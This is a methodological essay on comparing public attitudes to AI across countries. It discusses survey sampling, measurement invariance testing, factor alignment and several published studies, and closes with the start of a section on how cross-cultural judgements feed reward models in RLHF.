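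A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 respondents and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with three for a direct question. A difference between two countries would have to be about 18 points to be statistically significant. The method also gives no individual scores, so researchers can't put the answers into an ordinary factor model. And respondents who don't trust the method to protect them, perhaps because they suspect that the authorities are monitoring the survey, may lie about the number too.

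### Who takes part and who has an opinion

In the Melbourne survey's Indian sample, 87% had a degree, which shows how unrepresentative of the public an online panel can be. Recruitment can also differ between countries in the same survey. For an earlier survey that opened with the same question about knowledge of AI, Ipsos (2025) recruited Americans through its KnowledgePanel, whose members it selects at random. In other countries, it used online panels and river sampling, which recruits people while they browse the web.

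Sampling probably explains much of the odd result for India. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, 35% of Indians had heard nothing about AI and another 19% gave no answer. In Ipsos' survey for Google, only 6% said they knew nothing. If Ipsos recruited Indians online again, it will have missed many people who have never heard of AI. Sampling explains the Japanese result far less well, because only 11% of Pew's Japanese sample had heard nothing. The different wording and a stricter idea of what counts as knowing a lot are more likely explanations for Japan.

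Some people who take part in a survey may have no opinion. When Pew asked how the growing use of AI made people feel, 26% of Indians and 20% of people in Turkey and Nigeria gave no answer, compared with 1% or less in the United States, Japan and Australia. Whether researchers count these people affects the comparison. Of all Indians surveyed, 19% were mainly concerned about AI, well below Japan's 28%. Of those who answered, 26% were, almost the same as in Japan. Both figures are correct, so a ranking should state which one it uses.

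The same problem affects global totals. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that in 2021, 39% of people in 121 countries thought AI would mostly help, 28% thought it would mostly harm, and the remaining third gave neither answer.

Random samples and home visits reach people whom online panels miss. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *About the Poll* reports 143,459 interviews in 140 countries for the latest World Risk Poll, so this is feasible even on a global scale. But a survey of this size is expensive and has little room for any one topic. The entire risk questionnaire in 2019 took about ten minutes. Using different methods in different countries also makes answers harder to compare. Pew interviewed people by telephone in Japan, face to face in India and mostly online in the United States, and people may be franker on a website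 than with a visitor. Weighting an online sample is cheaper than visiting homes, but neither weighting nor statistical controls can supply the opinions of people who are never online.

Researchers can check whether such differences affect their conclusions. *Conditional Values* (2026) studied attitudes to AI in 24 countries, with fieldwork in 2024 for 16 of them and 2025 for the rest. Fieldwork date was almost unrelated to how favourable a country was to AI (−.08). The results also barely changed when the analysis used only the 170 of 192 survey measures with at least 20 valid answers in every country. These are useful checks on timing and missing answers, but, as *Conditional Values* acknowledges, they can't establish that the questions mean the same thing in every language.

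### Measures that rely less on rating scales

In a choice experiment, people choose between options instead of rating them. For example, they might choose between a more accurate medical AI system and one that keeps their data private. Researchers vary the features at random over many choices and estimate how much each one matters. The chance of choosing a system depends on the difference in value between the two, so a habit of giving high ratings can't affect the result.

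Suppose that in country A, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.04 to a system's value and privacy adds 0.40. People there would give up 10 points of accuracy for privacy. In country B, the values are 0.02 and 0.20, so people there would make the same trade. The smaller numbers could just mean that people in country B chose more carelessly, since random choices shrink all the estimates. Researchers comparing countries should therefore use the trade-offs rather than the raw estimates.

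*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this method to study which ethical principles 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia wanted AI systems to follow. But asking people to make choices doesn't solve the sampling problem. Of the Americans, 31% were aged 50 or over, compared with 11% of the Chinese and 7% of the Germans, so what looks like a national preference could be a preference of younger people. The study still used rating scales to measure general attitudes to AI.

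A more basic limitation is that choices show what people prefer, not how much they trust. People in two countries could make the same trade-offs between accuracy and privacy, even if those in one would happily use either system and those in the other would rather see a doctor. Adding a "neither" option helps, but the result then depends on the alternative, since refusing an AI diagnosis is easier in a country with plenty of doctors. Researchers also have to translate the descriptions of the systems, which raises the usual translation problems.

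Records of what people do avoid many of these problems. If someone lets an AI system book their travel without checking the result, they have relied on it, whatever they would say about trust in a survey. But most studies of AI attitudes only ask people how often they use AI. Barajeeh and colleagues, for example, had people rate their use from 0 to 10, which has the same problem of different standards. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest using logs instead. In their Japanese data, reported use of generative AI correlated only moderately with positive attitudes (.31) and hardly at all with negative ones (−.09).

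Logs of AI use would not measure trust, though. People use AI because their employer requires it, because it is free or because it works well in their language, and all of these vary between countries. Someone may use a chatbot daily but distrust it and check every answer. Lack of an internet connection can also keep people from using a chatbot they would trust completely. Logs also reveal very little about people's fears for society, such as whether they worry that AI will weaken democracy or help a government watch its citizens.

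## Which claims about countries survive when a scale fails the test?

Most claims about national attitudes to AI rest on finished surveys, whose questions can no longer be improved. When a scale fails an invariance test, or nobody has tested it, some of these claims can still be defended and others cannot, depending on what they compare.

### What each kind of claim needs

| Kind of claim | Example | What must be equal |
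|---|---|---|
| Ranking, or gap between averages | Indians trust AI more than Germans | Loadings and intercepts across countries |
| Link between country averages and a national characteristic | Democracies trust AI less | The same, or at least any biases must be unrelated to the characteristic |
| Difference in the strength of an association | Trust falls faster with age in Japan than in France | Loadings across countries |
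| Association within each country | In every country, people who know more about AI trust it more | Only which items belong to which construct |
| Trend within one country | Trust in AI fell in Japan | Loadings and intercepts over time in that country |
| Difference between trends | Trust fell more in Japan than in France | Loadings and intercepts over time in each country, and loadings across countries |

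Unequal intercepts undermine country rankings and comparisons of democracies or rich countries with others, but not comparisons of how strongly trust is associated with age or how fast it is changing. Unequal loadings undermine all of these comparisons. If the questions measure different things in different countries, even finding the same association everywhere means little, and only claims about a single country can still be made.

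Trends within a country are more reliable than rankings between countries because a constant bias cancels out when two years are compared. If the Japanese translation in the Melbourne surveys lowers every answer by half a point in both 2022 and 2024, it doesn't affect the fall of 0.7 points in Japanese willingness to rely on AI. The trend could still mislead, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and "AI" may have brought different products to mind in 2024.

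For claims about democracies or rich countries, the effect of a bias depends on how it varies across countries. Biases that vary randomly add noise to the country averages, which tends to weaken a correlation with democracy, but biases that are larger in less democratic countries can create a correlation where none exists.

### How large would the bias have to be?

A sensitivity analysis estimates how large an error would have to be to overturn a finding. To overturn a gap between two countries, the bias has to exceed the gap. If two countries differ by 0.3 points on a seven-item scale, a fault in one item would have to shift that item by 2.1 points to explain the whole gap. A habit of giving higher answers affects all seven items, so it would only have to add 0.3 points to each.

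A full ranking of countries is reliable only if the biases are small relative to the spread of the country averages. In Jungherr and colleagues' survey on military AI, the observed averages had a standard deviation of about 0.28 points. If part of that spread is bias with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, unrelated to people's real attitudes, the observed averages correlate at .93 with the true ones. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the correlation falls to .70, and many countries will be ranked in the wrong place.

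### A ranking of trust in scientists

Yang and Ma's reanalysis of the 68-country survey comes closest to a full demonstration, although it concerns scientists rather than AI. Respondents answered three questions on each of four topics: scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. In the original ranking, Egypt, India and Nigeria ranked highest, and Bolivia, Kazakhstan and Albania lowest.

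Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI only from .956 to .950, but requiring equal intercepts lowered it to .921, a drop nearly three times the usual limit. Requiring equal intercepts still lowered CFI by .020 in the 24 countries that met the strictest standards of fit, so the problem wasn't confined to a few unusual countries.

Alignment failed for competence and integrity, so the aligned ranking uses only benevolence and openness. Albania may be largely responsible for the failure on competence. It was the only country with competence loadings that the method flagged. Competence aligned in all five other versions of the analysis, which left out Albania, the survey weights or both, but integrity failed in every version. (Survey weights make a sample match the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education.)

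| Country | Original rank | Aligned rank | Aligned rank without weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 22 | 20 |
| DR Congo | 38 | 26 | 24 |
| Uruguay | 41 | 56 | 38 |
| Germany | 44 | 43 | 43 |
| South Korea | 50 | 61 | 63 |
| Ethiopia | 64 | 66 | 37 |
| Kazakhstan | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| Albania | 68 | 60 | 58 |

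The broad order survived, with a rank correlation of .971 between the original and aligned rankings, but most countries changed position, mainly because the aligned ranking leaves out two factors. The survey weights also mattered more than alignment, so the samples are probably the first concern with this ranking. Removing the weights from the aligned averages moves 56 countries by a median of two places, and Ethiopia by 29. Alignment moves 36 countries by a median of one place.

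However, Yang and Ma replaced the usual square-root penalty, which can set aside one badly biased item, with one that grows with the square of each difference. They chose it because it suits the index they used to judge whether alignment had worked. In the earlier example of two equally favourable publics and one odd item, a squared penalty gives a gap of 0.375 points, the same as the false gap in the raw averages. The close match between aligned and unaligned scores was therefore partly a result of the penalty, and it doesn't show that biased items had little effect.

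Even the top of the ranking is less certain than it looks. When Yang and Ma fitted the model to each country separately, using weights, it fell short of their standards for fit in India, Nigeria and Kenya, three of the original top four.

They also compared how the different scores relate to other variables. The table gives standardised coefficients from models covering 41,621 people in 51 countries.

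| Predictor of trust in scientists | Original score | Two factors, unaligned | Two factors, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National characteristics* | | | |
| Income inequality | .140 | .138 | .129 |
| Education spending | .066 | .053 | .046 |
| GDP per person | .036 | .033 | .034 |
| Science literacy | .025 | .014 | .003 |
| Academic freedom | .020 | .014 | .008 |
| Populism in politics | −.036 | −.016 | −.015 |
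| *Individual characteristics* | | | |
| Trust in the scientific method | .277 | .244 | .244 |
| Populist attitudes to science | −.031 | .004 | .003 |
| Age | .011 | −.016 | −.017 |

None of the coefficients for the six national characteristics changed significantly after alignment. People in more unequal countries rated scientists as more trustworthy both before and after alignment, and inequality was the only characteristic with a statistically significant link to the aligned scores. But 51 countries are too few to rule out moderate changes. The coefficient for science literacy, for instance, fell from .025 to almost zero.

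Among individuals, the strongest associations held, but some weak ones disappeared or reversed. People with populist attitudes to science trusted scientists slightly less on the original score and no less on the two-factor score. Older people trusted scientists slightly more on the original score and slightly less on the two-factor score. Alignment contributed almost nothing to either change, as one would expect when loadings are nearly equal. The changes came from leaving out competence and integrity, so the definition of trustworthiness mattered more here than the correction for bias.

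### Do democracies trust AI less?

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared the 47 country averages from the Melbourne survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. More democratic countries scored lower on trust in AI, perceived trustworthiness and acceptance. Controlling for each country's age structure, education, income and AI literacy shrank these differences, and the difference in trust was no longer statistically significant.

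The claim compares country averages, so it needs equal intercepts or biases unrelated to democracy. Kiss and Rosa-García describe many checks, but none tests invariance. They tried two other democracy indices, used democracy scores from 2017, accounted for individualism, and left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. The negative association persisted each time, but every check reused the same survey answers, so a bias in those answers would persist too.

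Their coefficients show how large such a bias would have to be. The table compares a country scoring 8 on the Democracy Index with one scoring 3.

| Outcome | Items | Lower in the democracy by, without controls | With all controls | Shift in one item that would explain the controlled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| Trustworthiness | 9 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 3.1 |
| Acceptance | 1 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

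(Differences are in points on the answer scale, which has five options for acceptance and seven for the other two.)

One faulty item could not produce the 0.90-point difference in trust, because it would have to shift by more than the six points that a seven-point scale allows. The 0.22-point difference that remains after controls is much more fragile. If people in democracies are more protective of their privacy, the trust item about sharing personal information could explain much of it. The acceptance result is even more fragile because it rests on one question. If the standard error stayed the same, a bias of about 0.05 points between the two countries would make the controlled association statistically insignificant.

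People in less democratic countries may be more cautious about criticising AI, which would create such a bias. The association held without four of the least democratic countries, which is some evidence that caution isn't the whole explanation. People in less democratic countries could also be more likely to choose high answers out of habit. Kiss and Rosa-García could check this by running the same analysis on concern about AI's risks. If concern were also lower in democracies, the habit would become a more likely explanation.

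The controls for AI literacy may already remove some of this bias. On their own, they cut the coefficient for trust from −0.179 to −0.051 per point of democracy. This may be because familiarity with AI raises trust and is more common in less democratic countries. But two of the three literacy measures are people's ratings of their own knowledge and skill, and people who rate themselves highly may also rate AI highly out of habit. Either way, the raw difference of 0.90 points is a poor estimate of how democracy itself is related to trust.

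### Who would let AI be their doctor?

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 online survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about using AI in a social role. On average across countries, 76% would use an AI companion, 61% would talk through a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, 50% would let an AI teach their child and 45% would let one diagnose them.

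The study also found that willingness differed by nearly 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest countries, after adjusting for gender, trust in online information and several measures of mood and outlook. Comparing averages like this requires equal intercepts across countries, but Yankouskaya and colleagues report no test of invariance between countries. A single factor fitted the four answers well (CFI .962), but they estimated one set of loadings for everyone, which can't show whether the loadings differ between countries. Four items are enough to test this, so they or others could do so with the same data.

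Bias alone could explain the largest gap only if nearly 30% of people in the most willing country agreed with statements that they would reject if they used the scale like people in the least willing one. That is a large share, so Egypt, near the top, is probably more willing than France, near the bottom, at least among the kinds of people who join online surveys. But a five-point gap between two countries in the middle could easily be an artefact. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's design and weighting were not suited to comparing countries, and they suggest adding vignettes to future surveys.

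The order of the four roles doesn't depend on equal intercepts in the same way. A national habit of agreeing raises all four percentages, so it largely cancels when one compares them. Wording is a bigger problem. The companion statement mentions support with "day-to-day tasks", which could describe an ordinary digital assistant, so its first place may be weak evidence about companionship. The analysis also establishes only the average order, not the order in each country. Doctor and teacher are less than five points apart, and a slightly milder translation could swap them.

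The most secure finding is that women were less willing than men to accept AI in all four roles. After adjustment, 35% of women and 49% of men would let an AI diagnose them. Differences in translation don't undermine this finding because it compares women and men in the same country, but the questions still have to work the same way for both. The AIAS-4 failed that requirement when Gomez-Baya and colleagues tested it on Spanish students, and Yankouskaya and colleagues report no such test.

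The article also reports that trust in online information was the strongest predictor of willingness in every role. This association requires only roughly equal loadings, but the article contradicts itself on how the trust question was scored. It labels 5 as "completely trust" and then says that higher scores mean less trust. Someone should check the direction of the association in the data before relying on it.

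### What predicts trust in each of 12 countries?

In *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) asked what predicts trust in AI within each country, a question that avoids most of these problems. They surveyed 11,259 regular users of smart technology and analysed each country separately. In all 12, people trusted AI more if they had positive attitudes to it or felt that technology connected them with others.

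This claim doesn't require equal loadings or equal intercepts. The standardised coefficients within Japan would stay the same if all answers there were one point lower or half as spread out. The questions only have to measure broadly the same things everywhere. Cvetkovic and colleagues report no invariance test, but they checked that their multi-item scales were reliable in each country, which is most of what this claim requires.

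The result could still arise if some people in a country tend to choose higher numbers than others. Those people would report more trust, more positive attitudes and more connection. The attitude and connection items are all worded positively, but the autonomy and competence items describe problems, such as technology intruding in one's life, so a high score on those two scales presumably means disagreeing with the items. Choosing high numbers would therefore strengthen the link between trust and the positively worded scales and weaken or reverse the link with the other two. The results somewhat fit this pattern. Connection and positive attitudes predicted trust in every country, autonomy in only four (negatively in South Africa) and competence in only one. The real associations may also differ, but the wording makes it hard to tell.

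The study's conclusion that confidence in learning to use AI matters only in certain countries is weaker. It rests on which coefficients were statistically significant, which depends on sample size. The coefficient was .10 in Ireland and .07 in the United States, but only the American one was significant, because the analysis included 1,269 Americans and 340 Irish people. A few differences do look too large to be due to chance, such as .20 in Brazil compared with .05 in Japan. To interpret them, researchers would need to test whether the loadings are equal and whether the single trust question is equally reliable in the countries being compared.

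Ranking the 12 countries by average trust would be much riskier, and the data contain a striking warning.

| Survey panel | Average trust in AI, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Dynata | Brazil 4.55, South Africa 4.45, Japan 3.81, Portugal 3.79, Australia 3.45, United States 3.42 |
| Norstat | Finland 3.37, Italy 3.28, Poland 3.22, France 3.19, Germany 3.14, Ireland 3.01 |

Every country surveyed through Dynata scored higher than every country surveyed through Norstat. The same is true of trust in companies that develop AI and trust in social media companies. All the Norstat countries are European, so some of the gap between Europe and the rest of the world may come from who was in the panels rather than from Europeans trusting AI less. Portugal is also European, but Dynata recruited its sample, and the Portuguese scored half a point above the Italians. The Dynata samples were also younger on average.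 Differences between panels affect the associations within each country much less, because each analysis uses people from one panel.

### Polls with a single question

An invariance test doesn't work on a single question, such as the trust question in the 12-country study or the acceptance question in the Melbourne survey, because there are no other items to compare it with. If two countries' averages differ by one point, their attitudes may differ, or people with the same attitude may answer differently in each country (unequal intercepts). The data fit both explanations perfectly. A larger sample measures the gap more precisely but doesn't show which explanation is right.

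Polls with different wording can partly replace additional items. In the Pew survey that Rice and Wu analysed, Indians were the most likely to call AI good for society and the French the least. In the 35-country survey, Indians were again among the most willing to use AI and the French among the least. Pew asked people to choose between good and bad, while the other survey asked them to agree or disagree with statements about specific uses. The surveys also used different interview methods and were more than three years apart. A mistranslation in one wouldn't affect the other, and a habit of agreeing can't easily explain why someone chose "good" over "bad". Together, the two polls therefore make the contrast between India and France more believable than either does alone.

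Comparing Japan with France shows why it is useful to look for disagreement between surveys. The Japanese were far more positive than the French in the Pew survey, but equally trusting in the Melbourne one. In the 12-country study they were 0.6 points more trusting, though the Japanese and French samples came from different panels. Anyone who claims that the Japanese are more favourable to AI than the French should therefore specify what they are more favourable to.

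Agreement between polls counts for less when they share a weakness. Ten online surveys that all miss poor and rural Indians will agree and still be wrong about India. Polls are also more informative when the same bias would push their results in opposite directions. Indians were among the most afraid of AI in Dong and colleagues' survey. They may have both strong hopes and strong fears, or some may simply choose high numbers. Another poll asking only about the benefits of AI wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because both would produce high scores.

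Researchers also cannot run an invariance test by combining separate polls, because the test relies on how answers to different questions vary together, and different people answered each poll. They would have to ask the same people in each country the questions from several polls.

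## Must a scale pass an invariance test before countries can be compared?

Methodologists disagree about whether a scale needs scalar invariance, meaning equal loadings and intercepts across countries, before researchers can use it to rank those countries. This matters for AI surveys because few of their scales have clearly passed a test of scalar invariance, and nobody has tested most of the others.

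The AIAS-4 is a good case for judging the arguments. Americans scored 1.31 points above Poles on future use, roughly 0.8 points more than their other answers would predict. The item reads "I think I will use AI technology in the future," according to *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), which used the scale. A researcher could treat the extra 0.8 points as a bias to remove, or could decide that expecting to use AI is part of being favourable to it and that Americans really are that much more favourable.

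### Why the standard view requires invariance

De Beuckelaer and Swinnen, in *Biased Latent Variable Mean Comparisons due to Measurement Noninvariance*, attribute the requirement to several authors, including Meredith (1993). The reasoning is that when intercepts differ between countries, researchers can't tell how much of a gap in scores reflects attitudes without deciding which items to trust.

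In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) cites Davidov and colleagues among those who conclude that researchers can't compare groups without invariance. Bratt also quotes Leitgöb and colleagues' stronger claim that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared".

Passing an invariance test doesn't guarantee that countries can be compared, because the test can miss a bias that affects all the items. Bratt found an example in the European Social Survey, which asks about trust in other people and in political institutions. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people completed themselves. Reported trust in those countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, while countries that kept interviewers had no such drop. People had probably been giving interviewers more trusting answers.

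Factor alignment didn't reveal that the measures were less comparable than usual in the pandemic round. It flagged fewer loadings and intercepts as unequal in that round than in the rounds before and after. For social trust, it flagged 6.9%, compared with 7.6% in the round before and 11.4% in the round after. For political trust, it flagged 18.3%, compared with 27.1% and 23.0%.

### Can external evidence replace the test?

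The most radical criticism comes from Christian Welzel, Ronald Inglehart and their colleagues, who study how values differ between societies. Their main example is an index of emancipative values, roughly how much people value freedom of choice and equality. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argue that a construct's items can correlate weakly among individuals even when its country averages correlate strongly with other national characteristics. They want these country-level correlations to be the main criterion of validity.

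In principle, country averages can contain information about countries even when a factor model of individuals within each country finds no common attitude. Suppose that, within every country, people who expect to use AI are no more likely than others to think it is good for humanity. If both opinions are more common in richer countries, the country averages will still rise together.

In a 2021 article that drew two replies, Welzel and colleagues argued, among other things, that a values score needn't reflect a single underlying attitude. Bratt illustrates the idea with alcohol consumption, which is the sum of a person's beer, wine and spirits even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine. Researchers call this a formative measure because the items make up the construct. In the factor model, which is reflective, the construct causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In *Why Measurement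 Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that Welzel and colleagues don't justify the formative view well enough or discuss the difficulties it creates for validating a scale.

The AIAS-4 would be hard to defend as a formative measure. Grassini chose its items because they correlate strongly, and in the British data the item on future use shares about two thirds of its variance with the common factor. People can find AI both useful and threatening, so the designers of a formative index of attitudes to AI would have a good reason to keep the item about AI as a threat, which Grassini dropped. They would also have to decide how much weight to give to whether people expect to use AI.

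In their rejoinder, *Against the mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert call non-invariance an arithmetic artefact of comparing groups with different averages on scales that have fixed ends. When almost everyone in a country gives the same answer, the items have little variation to share. The variance of a yes-or-no question is .25 when half of people say yes, but only .0475 when 95% do. A country could therefore fail the invariance test because most of its people give the same answer.

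Meuleman and colleagues point out that some factor methods are designed for ordered answers. In the item response model, for example, raising the log odds of "yes" by one increases agreement from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. The model therefore accounts for answers bunching near the top and doesn't count this as bias. Even these methods can't estimate a loading precisely when answers hardly vary, so Welzel and colleagues' argument has some merit for countries with near-unanimous opinions. But a ceiling effect doesn't explain the AIAS-4 result. The American average on future use was 7.14 out of 10, the highest in the study, so a ceiling would have made the gap with Poland look smaller.

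Welzel and colleagues also argue that averaging over a whole country removes most measurement error. This is true of random error. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error in the average of 1,000 people has a standard deviation of only 0.06. But averaging can't remove a bias that everyone in a country shares, such as one caused by a mistranslation.

Instead of invariance testing, they propose external validation, which means checking whether country averages relate to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues object that this check already assumes the averages are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (*Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, 2023) agree that narrow use of factor tests can mislead, but warn that results can fit a theory and still be biased.

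In *The mismeasure of comparability* (2026), Sterner and Goretzko simulated how unequal intercepts affect the correlations between country scores and external measures. Unequal intercepts generally made these correlations weaker and less stable. However, bias in the same direction as the construct strengthened them, while bias in the opposite direction suppressed them.

To illustrate how large these effects could be, suppose that countries' real attitudes to AI correlate at .50 with how much their people use it, and that the bias in the scores varies half as much between countries as the attitudes do.

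| Bias in a country's score | Correlation between scores and AI use |
|---|---|
| None | .50 |
| Unrelated to AI use | .45 |
| Higher where people use AI more | .64 |
| Lower where people use AI more | .21 |

(In the last two rows, the bias correlates with AI use at .6 and −.6, and is related to attitudes only through AI use.)

The strongest correlation comes from biased scores, so a researcher who chose the version of a scale that correlated best with external measures could choose the most biased one. Even if attitudes were unrelated to AI use, the bias in the third row would produce a correlation of .27.

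For the AIAS-4, the answer could depend on which external measure is used. Including the item on future use would probably strengthen the scale's correlation with actual AI use, because the item is about use. A stronger correlation wouldn't show that the item measures how favourable people are towards AI. The study also covers only three countries, and a correlation across three countries has to exceed .99 to be statistically significant, compared with about .36 across 30.

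A strong correlation with an outside variable can also obscure what an index measures. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that Welzel's index is non-invariant and combines dimensions that relate differently to democracy. A strong correlation with democracy could then come mostly from one dimension, while the ranking of countries depends on all of them. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, reports that when he and a colleague tried to test a related index, they found so much non-invariance that the software couldn't fit the models. Welzel replied, in a response Rudnev posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, that demanding internal coherence leads researchers to reject measures that are strongly related to the things they should predict.

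### Choosing which difference to measure

Robitzsch and Lüdtke offer a different argument, that a comparison can be meaningful without invariance because a researcher always has to choose a definition of the difference between groups. All reasonable definitions give the same answer if every item shows the same gap, but otherwise the researcher has to choose how much weight to give each item, and the data can't determine those weights.

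On the AIAS-4, Americans score 0.71 points above Poles when the four item gaps are averaged. If all loadings are equal, factor alignment with its usual penalty would give 0.51, because it gives almost no weight to the odd item, on expecting to use AI. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is how much more strongly Americans agree with the four statements on average, and the second is the difference in one shared attitude that would best account for most of the items. Someone who thinks expecting to use AI is part of the attitude should prefer the first figure, and someone who thinks it is separate should prefer the second.

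Robitzsch and Lüdtke are right that no statistical method can choose a definition, but choosing one doesn't correct a bad translation. If the Polish item sounded like a firmer commitment than the English one, 0.71 would still describe the answers correctly but would exaggerate the difference between the publics. Robitzsch and Lüdtke seem to accept this, since Bratt quotes them as saying that invariance tests shouldn't replace "the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence".

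The choice of definition sometimes makes little practical difference. Bratt compared simple averages with aligned scores for 39 countries over 11 rounds of the European Social Survey, with data from 546,954 people. Within each round, the two sets of country scores correlated at .994 or more for social trust and .983 or more for political trust. Simple averages are also easier to understand, and researchers can compare them across datasets. Bratt considers them good enough to describe differences between countries, though they make the results look more precise than they are.

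Agreement between simple and aligned scores doesn't show that either is right, because both come from the same answers and share any bias in them. In the pandemic round, the change of method had made some countries incomparable, yet the two scores still correlated at .995 for social trust and .994 for political trust.

The two scores also agreed less well in some comparisons over time, correlating at only .79 across rounds for political trust in Belgium. This may be because trust varies less over time within one country than it does across Europe, so the same small bias matters more. Researchers therefore can't assume that simple averages will work as well for AI attitudes, especially where countries differ little.

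### Bias or a real difference?

Kusano and colleagues (2025) argue that strict invariance requirements can hide theoretically important differences between countries. They want researchers to separate method bias from differences that are part of the construct. A hiring test should give equally able applicants the same expected score whatever their culture, so an employer has good reason to remove cultural influences on the answers, but someone comparing societies may be studying those influences.

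This is the most useful way to think about the AIAS-4 result, although its two categories leave something out.

| Possible reason for the extra 0.8 points | What kind of difference it is | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Grassini's respondents first read that streaming recommendations count as AI | Method bias | Show the same text to a random half of a Polish sample |
| The Polish item is harder to agree with | Method bias | Interview Polish and English speakers about its meaning |
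| More Americans have jobs that require AI | Real, but a difference in circumstances | Ask people why they expect to use AI |
| Americans are keener to try AI | Arguably part of the attitude | Ask whether they would use AI if they had a free choice |

Someone who dislikes AI may correctly predict that they will use it because their job requires it. Their answer then reflects the job requirement rather than their attitude, though the survey isn't at fault. An invariance test can't distinguish this from a bad translation.

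Grassini recruited the British and American respondents from the same platform and gave them the same introduction in the same language. Americans still scored 0.95 points higher than the British on future use, but only about 0.6 points higher on the other items. The extra gap of nearly 0.4 points is probably too large to be chance. Translation and the introduction therefore can't explain the whole American excess over Poland, though they could explain the remaining 0.45 points or so. Differences in who joins the platform in each country could still matter.

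Kusano and colleagues use correlations with external indices to separate bias from real differences, and adjust for the make-up of the samples. Sterner and Goretzko reply that adjusting total scores for demographics doesn't correct bias in particular items. For example, a researcher who adjusted the total score for the Polish respondents' greater age still wouldn't know whether younger people like AI more or only expect to use it more.

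### How much the verdict depends on the test

The dispute matters more because researchers can reach different conclusions about invariance from the same answers. In Bratt's data, the chi-square test rejected both equal loadings and equal intercepts across countries. The usual limits on changes in CFI and RMSEA gave some support for equal loadings but not for equal intercepts. For social trust, alignment flagged less than 20% of the loadings and intercepts as differing across countries, a level its developers originally considered acceptable for comparing groups. For political trust, it flagged 20% to 41%. When Bratt put both kinds of trust into one model, it flagged 30% to 66%.

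The flagged items also varied from round to round, even among the 12 countries that took part every time. A few problems recurred, such as the loading for the French version of the item asking whether people are fair. A problem that appears in several independent samples is much better evidence of a measurement difference than one that appears once.

Sample size matters for alignment too, because the version Bratt used relies on a significance test to determine what to flag. Suppose answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1.3 points among people with the same attitude, and one country's translation shifts those answers by 0.2 points. With 100 respondents in that country, the shift is about 1.5 standard errors and would usually go unnoticed, but with 1,000 it is nearly five standard errors and would almost certainly be flagged. Bratt warns that strict requirements could therefore encourage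 researchers to use smaller samples.

Adding countries can also change the result, because alignment compares each country's loadings and intercepts with an average across countries. New countries can shift that average and change which countries look unusual.

Oberski argues in *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest to Measurement Invariance* that a test with fixed cut-offs may reject a scale because of slight violations that don't affect the comparison, or pass one whose violations seriously distort it. He proposes estimating how much the result of interest would change if a given equality restriction were wrong.

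On the AIAS-4, letting the intercept of the future-use item differ between countries would leave Americans clearly ahead but swap Poland and the United Kingdom. The Americans' lead is therefore much more secure than the order of the other two, a difference that a single pass or fail for the whole scale doesn't show. Fixed cut-offs are least informative for borderline scales such as the AILRSE-5, which pass or fail depending on whose limit one uses.

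In a passage that Bratt quotes, Funder and Gardiner call the "prohibitionist tone" of these discussions "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They fear that researchers who take the trouble to collect data in several countries will be worse off than those who study only students on their own campus.

Funder and Gardiner's worry could apply to AI research, where few studies of attitude scales sample more than one country. But the largest international AI surveys were published without any invariance test, so the requirement can hardly have held them back. The sensible response is to publish failed tests, as Talik and colleagues did. Their failed test was more informative about comparing countries than another successful validation in one country would have been.

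### What the two sides agree on

Nobody in this dispute defends ranking countries without any evidence that their scores are comparable. Welzel and colleagues want external evidence, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke want substantive reasons to think the questions work the same way across countries. Both sides also see some use in testing. Robitzsch and Lüdtke accept that invariance tests help researchers understand their data, and Robitzsch develops software for them. Bratt defends simple averages but calls testing a crucial part of cross-cultural research.

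Several defenders of testing have also moved away from treating it as a requirement for comparing countries. Sterner and Goretzko, like Kusano and colleagues, want to make this change. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, object to using invariance as a "gateway test" that only permits further analysis. They suggest writing down what might cause people with the same attitude to answer differently and including those causes in the statistical model.

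For the AIAS-4, researchers could let the intercept of the future-use item depend on age, job requirements and the introduction people read, and see how much of the difference between countries remains. The existing data don't allow this for Poland, but a new study could recruit people in the same way in all three countries and show the introduction to a randomly chosen half.

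## Does the same problem affect the preference data used to align AI systems?

AI developers also collect judgements from people in many countries and use them to decide how their models should behave. If a score or a choice means something different in India than in the United States, a developer who pools data from the two countries makes much the same mistake as a pollster who ranks them. The developer's mistake can have more serious effects than a misleading ranking because it can change how a chatbot responds to its users.

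### From judgements to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see several answers to the same prompt and either choose the best or score each one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how much people will like it. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

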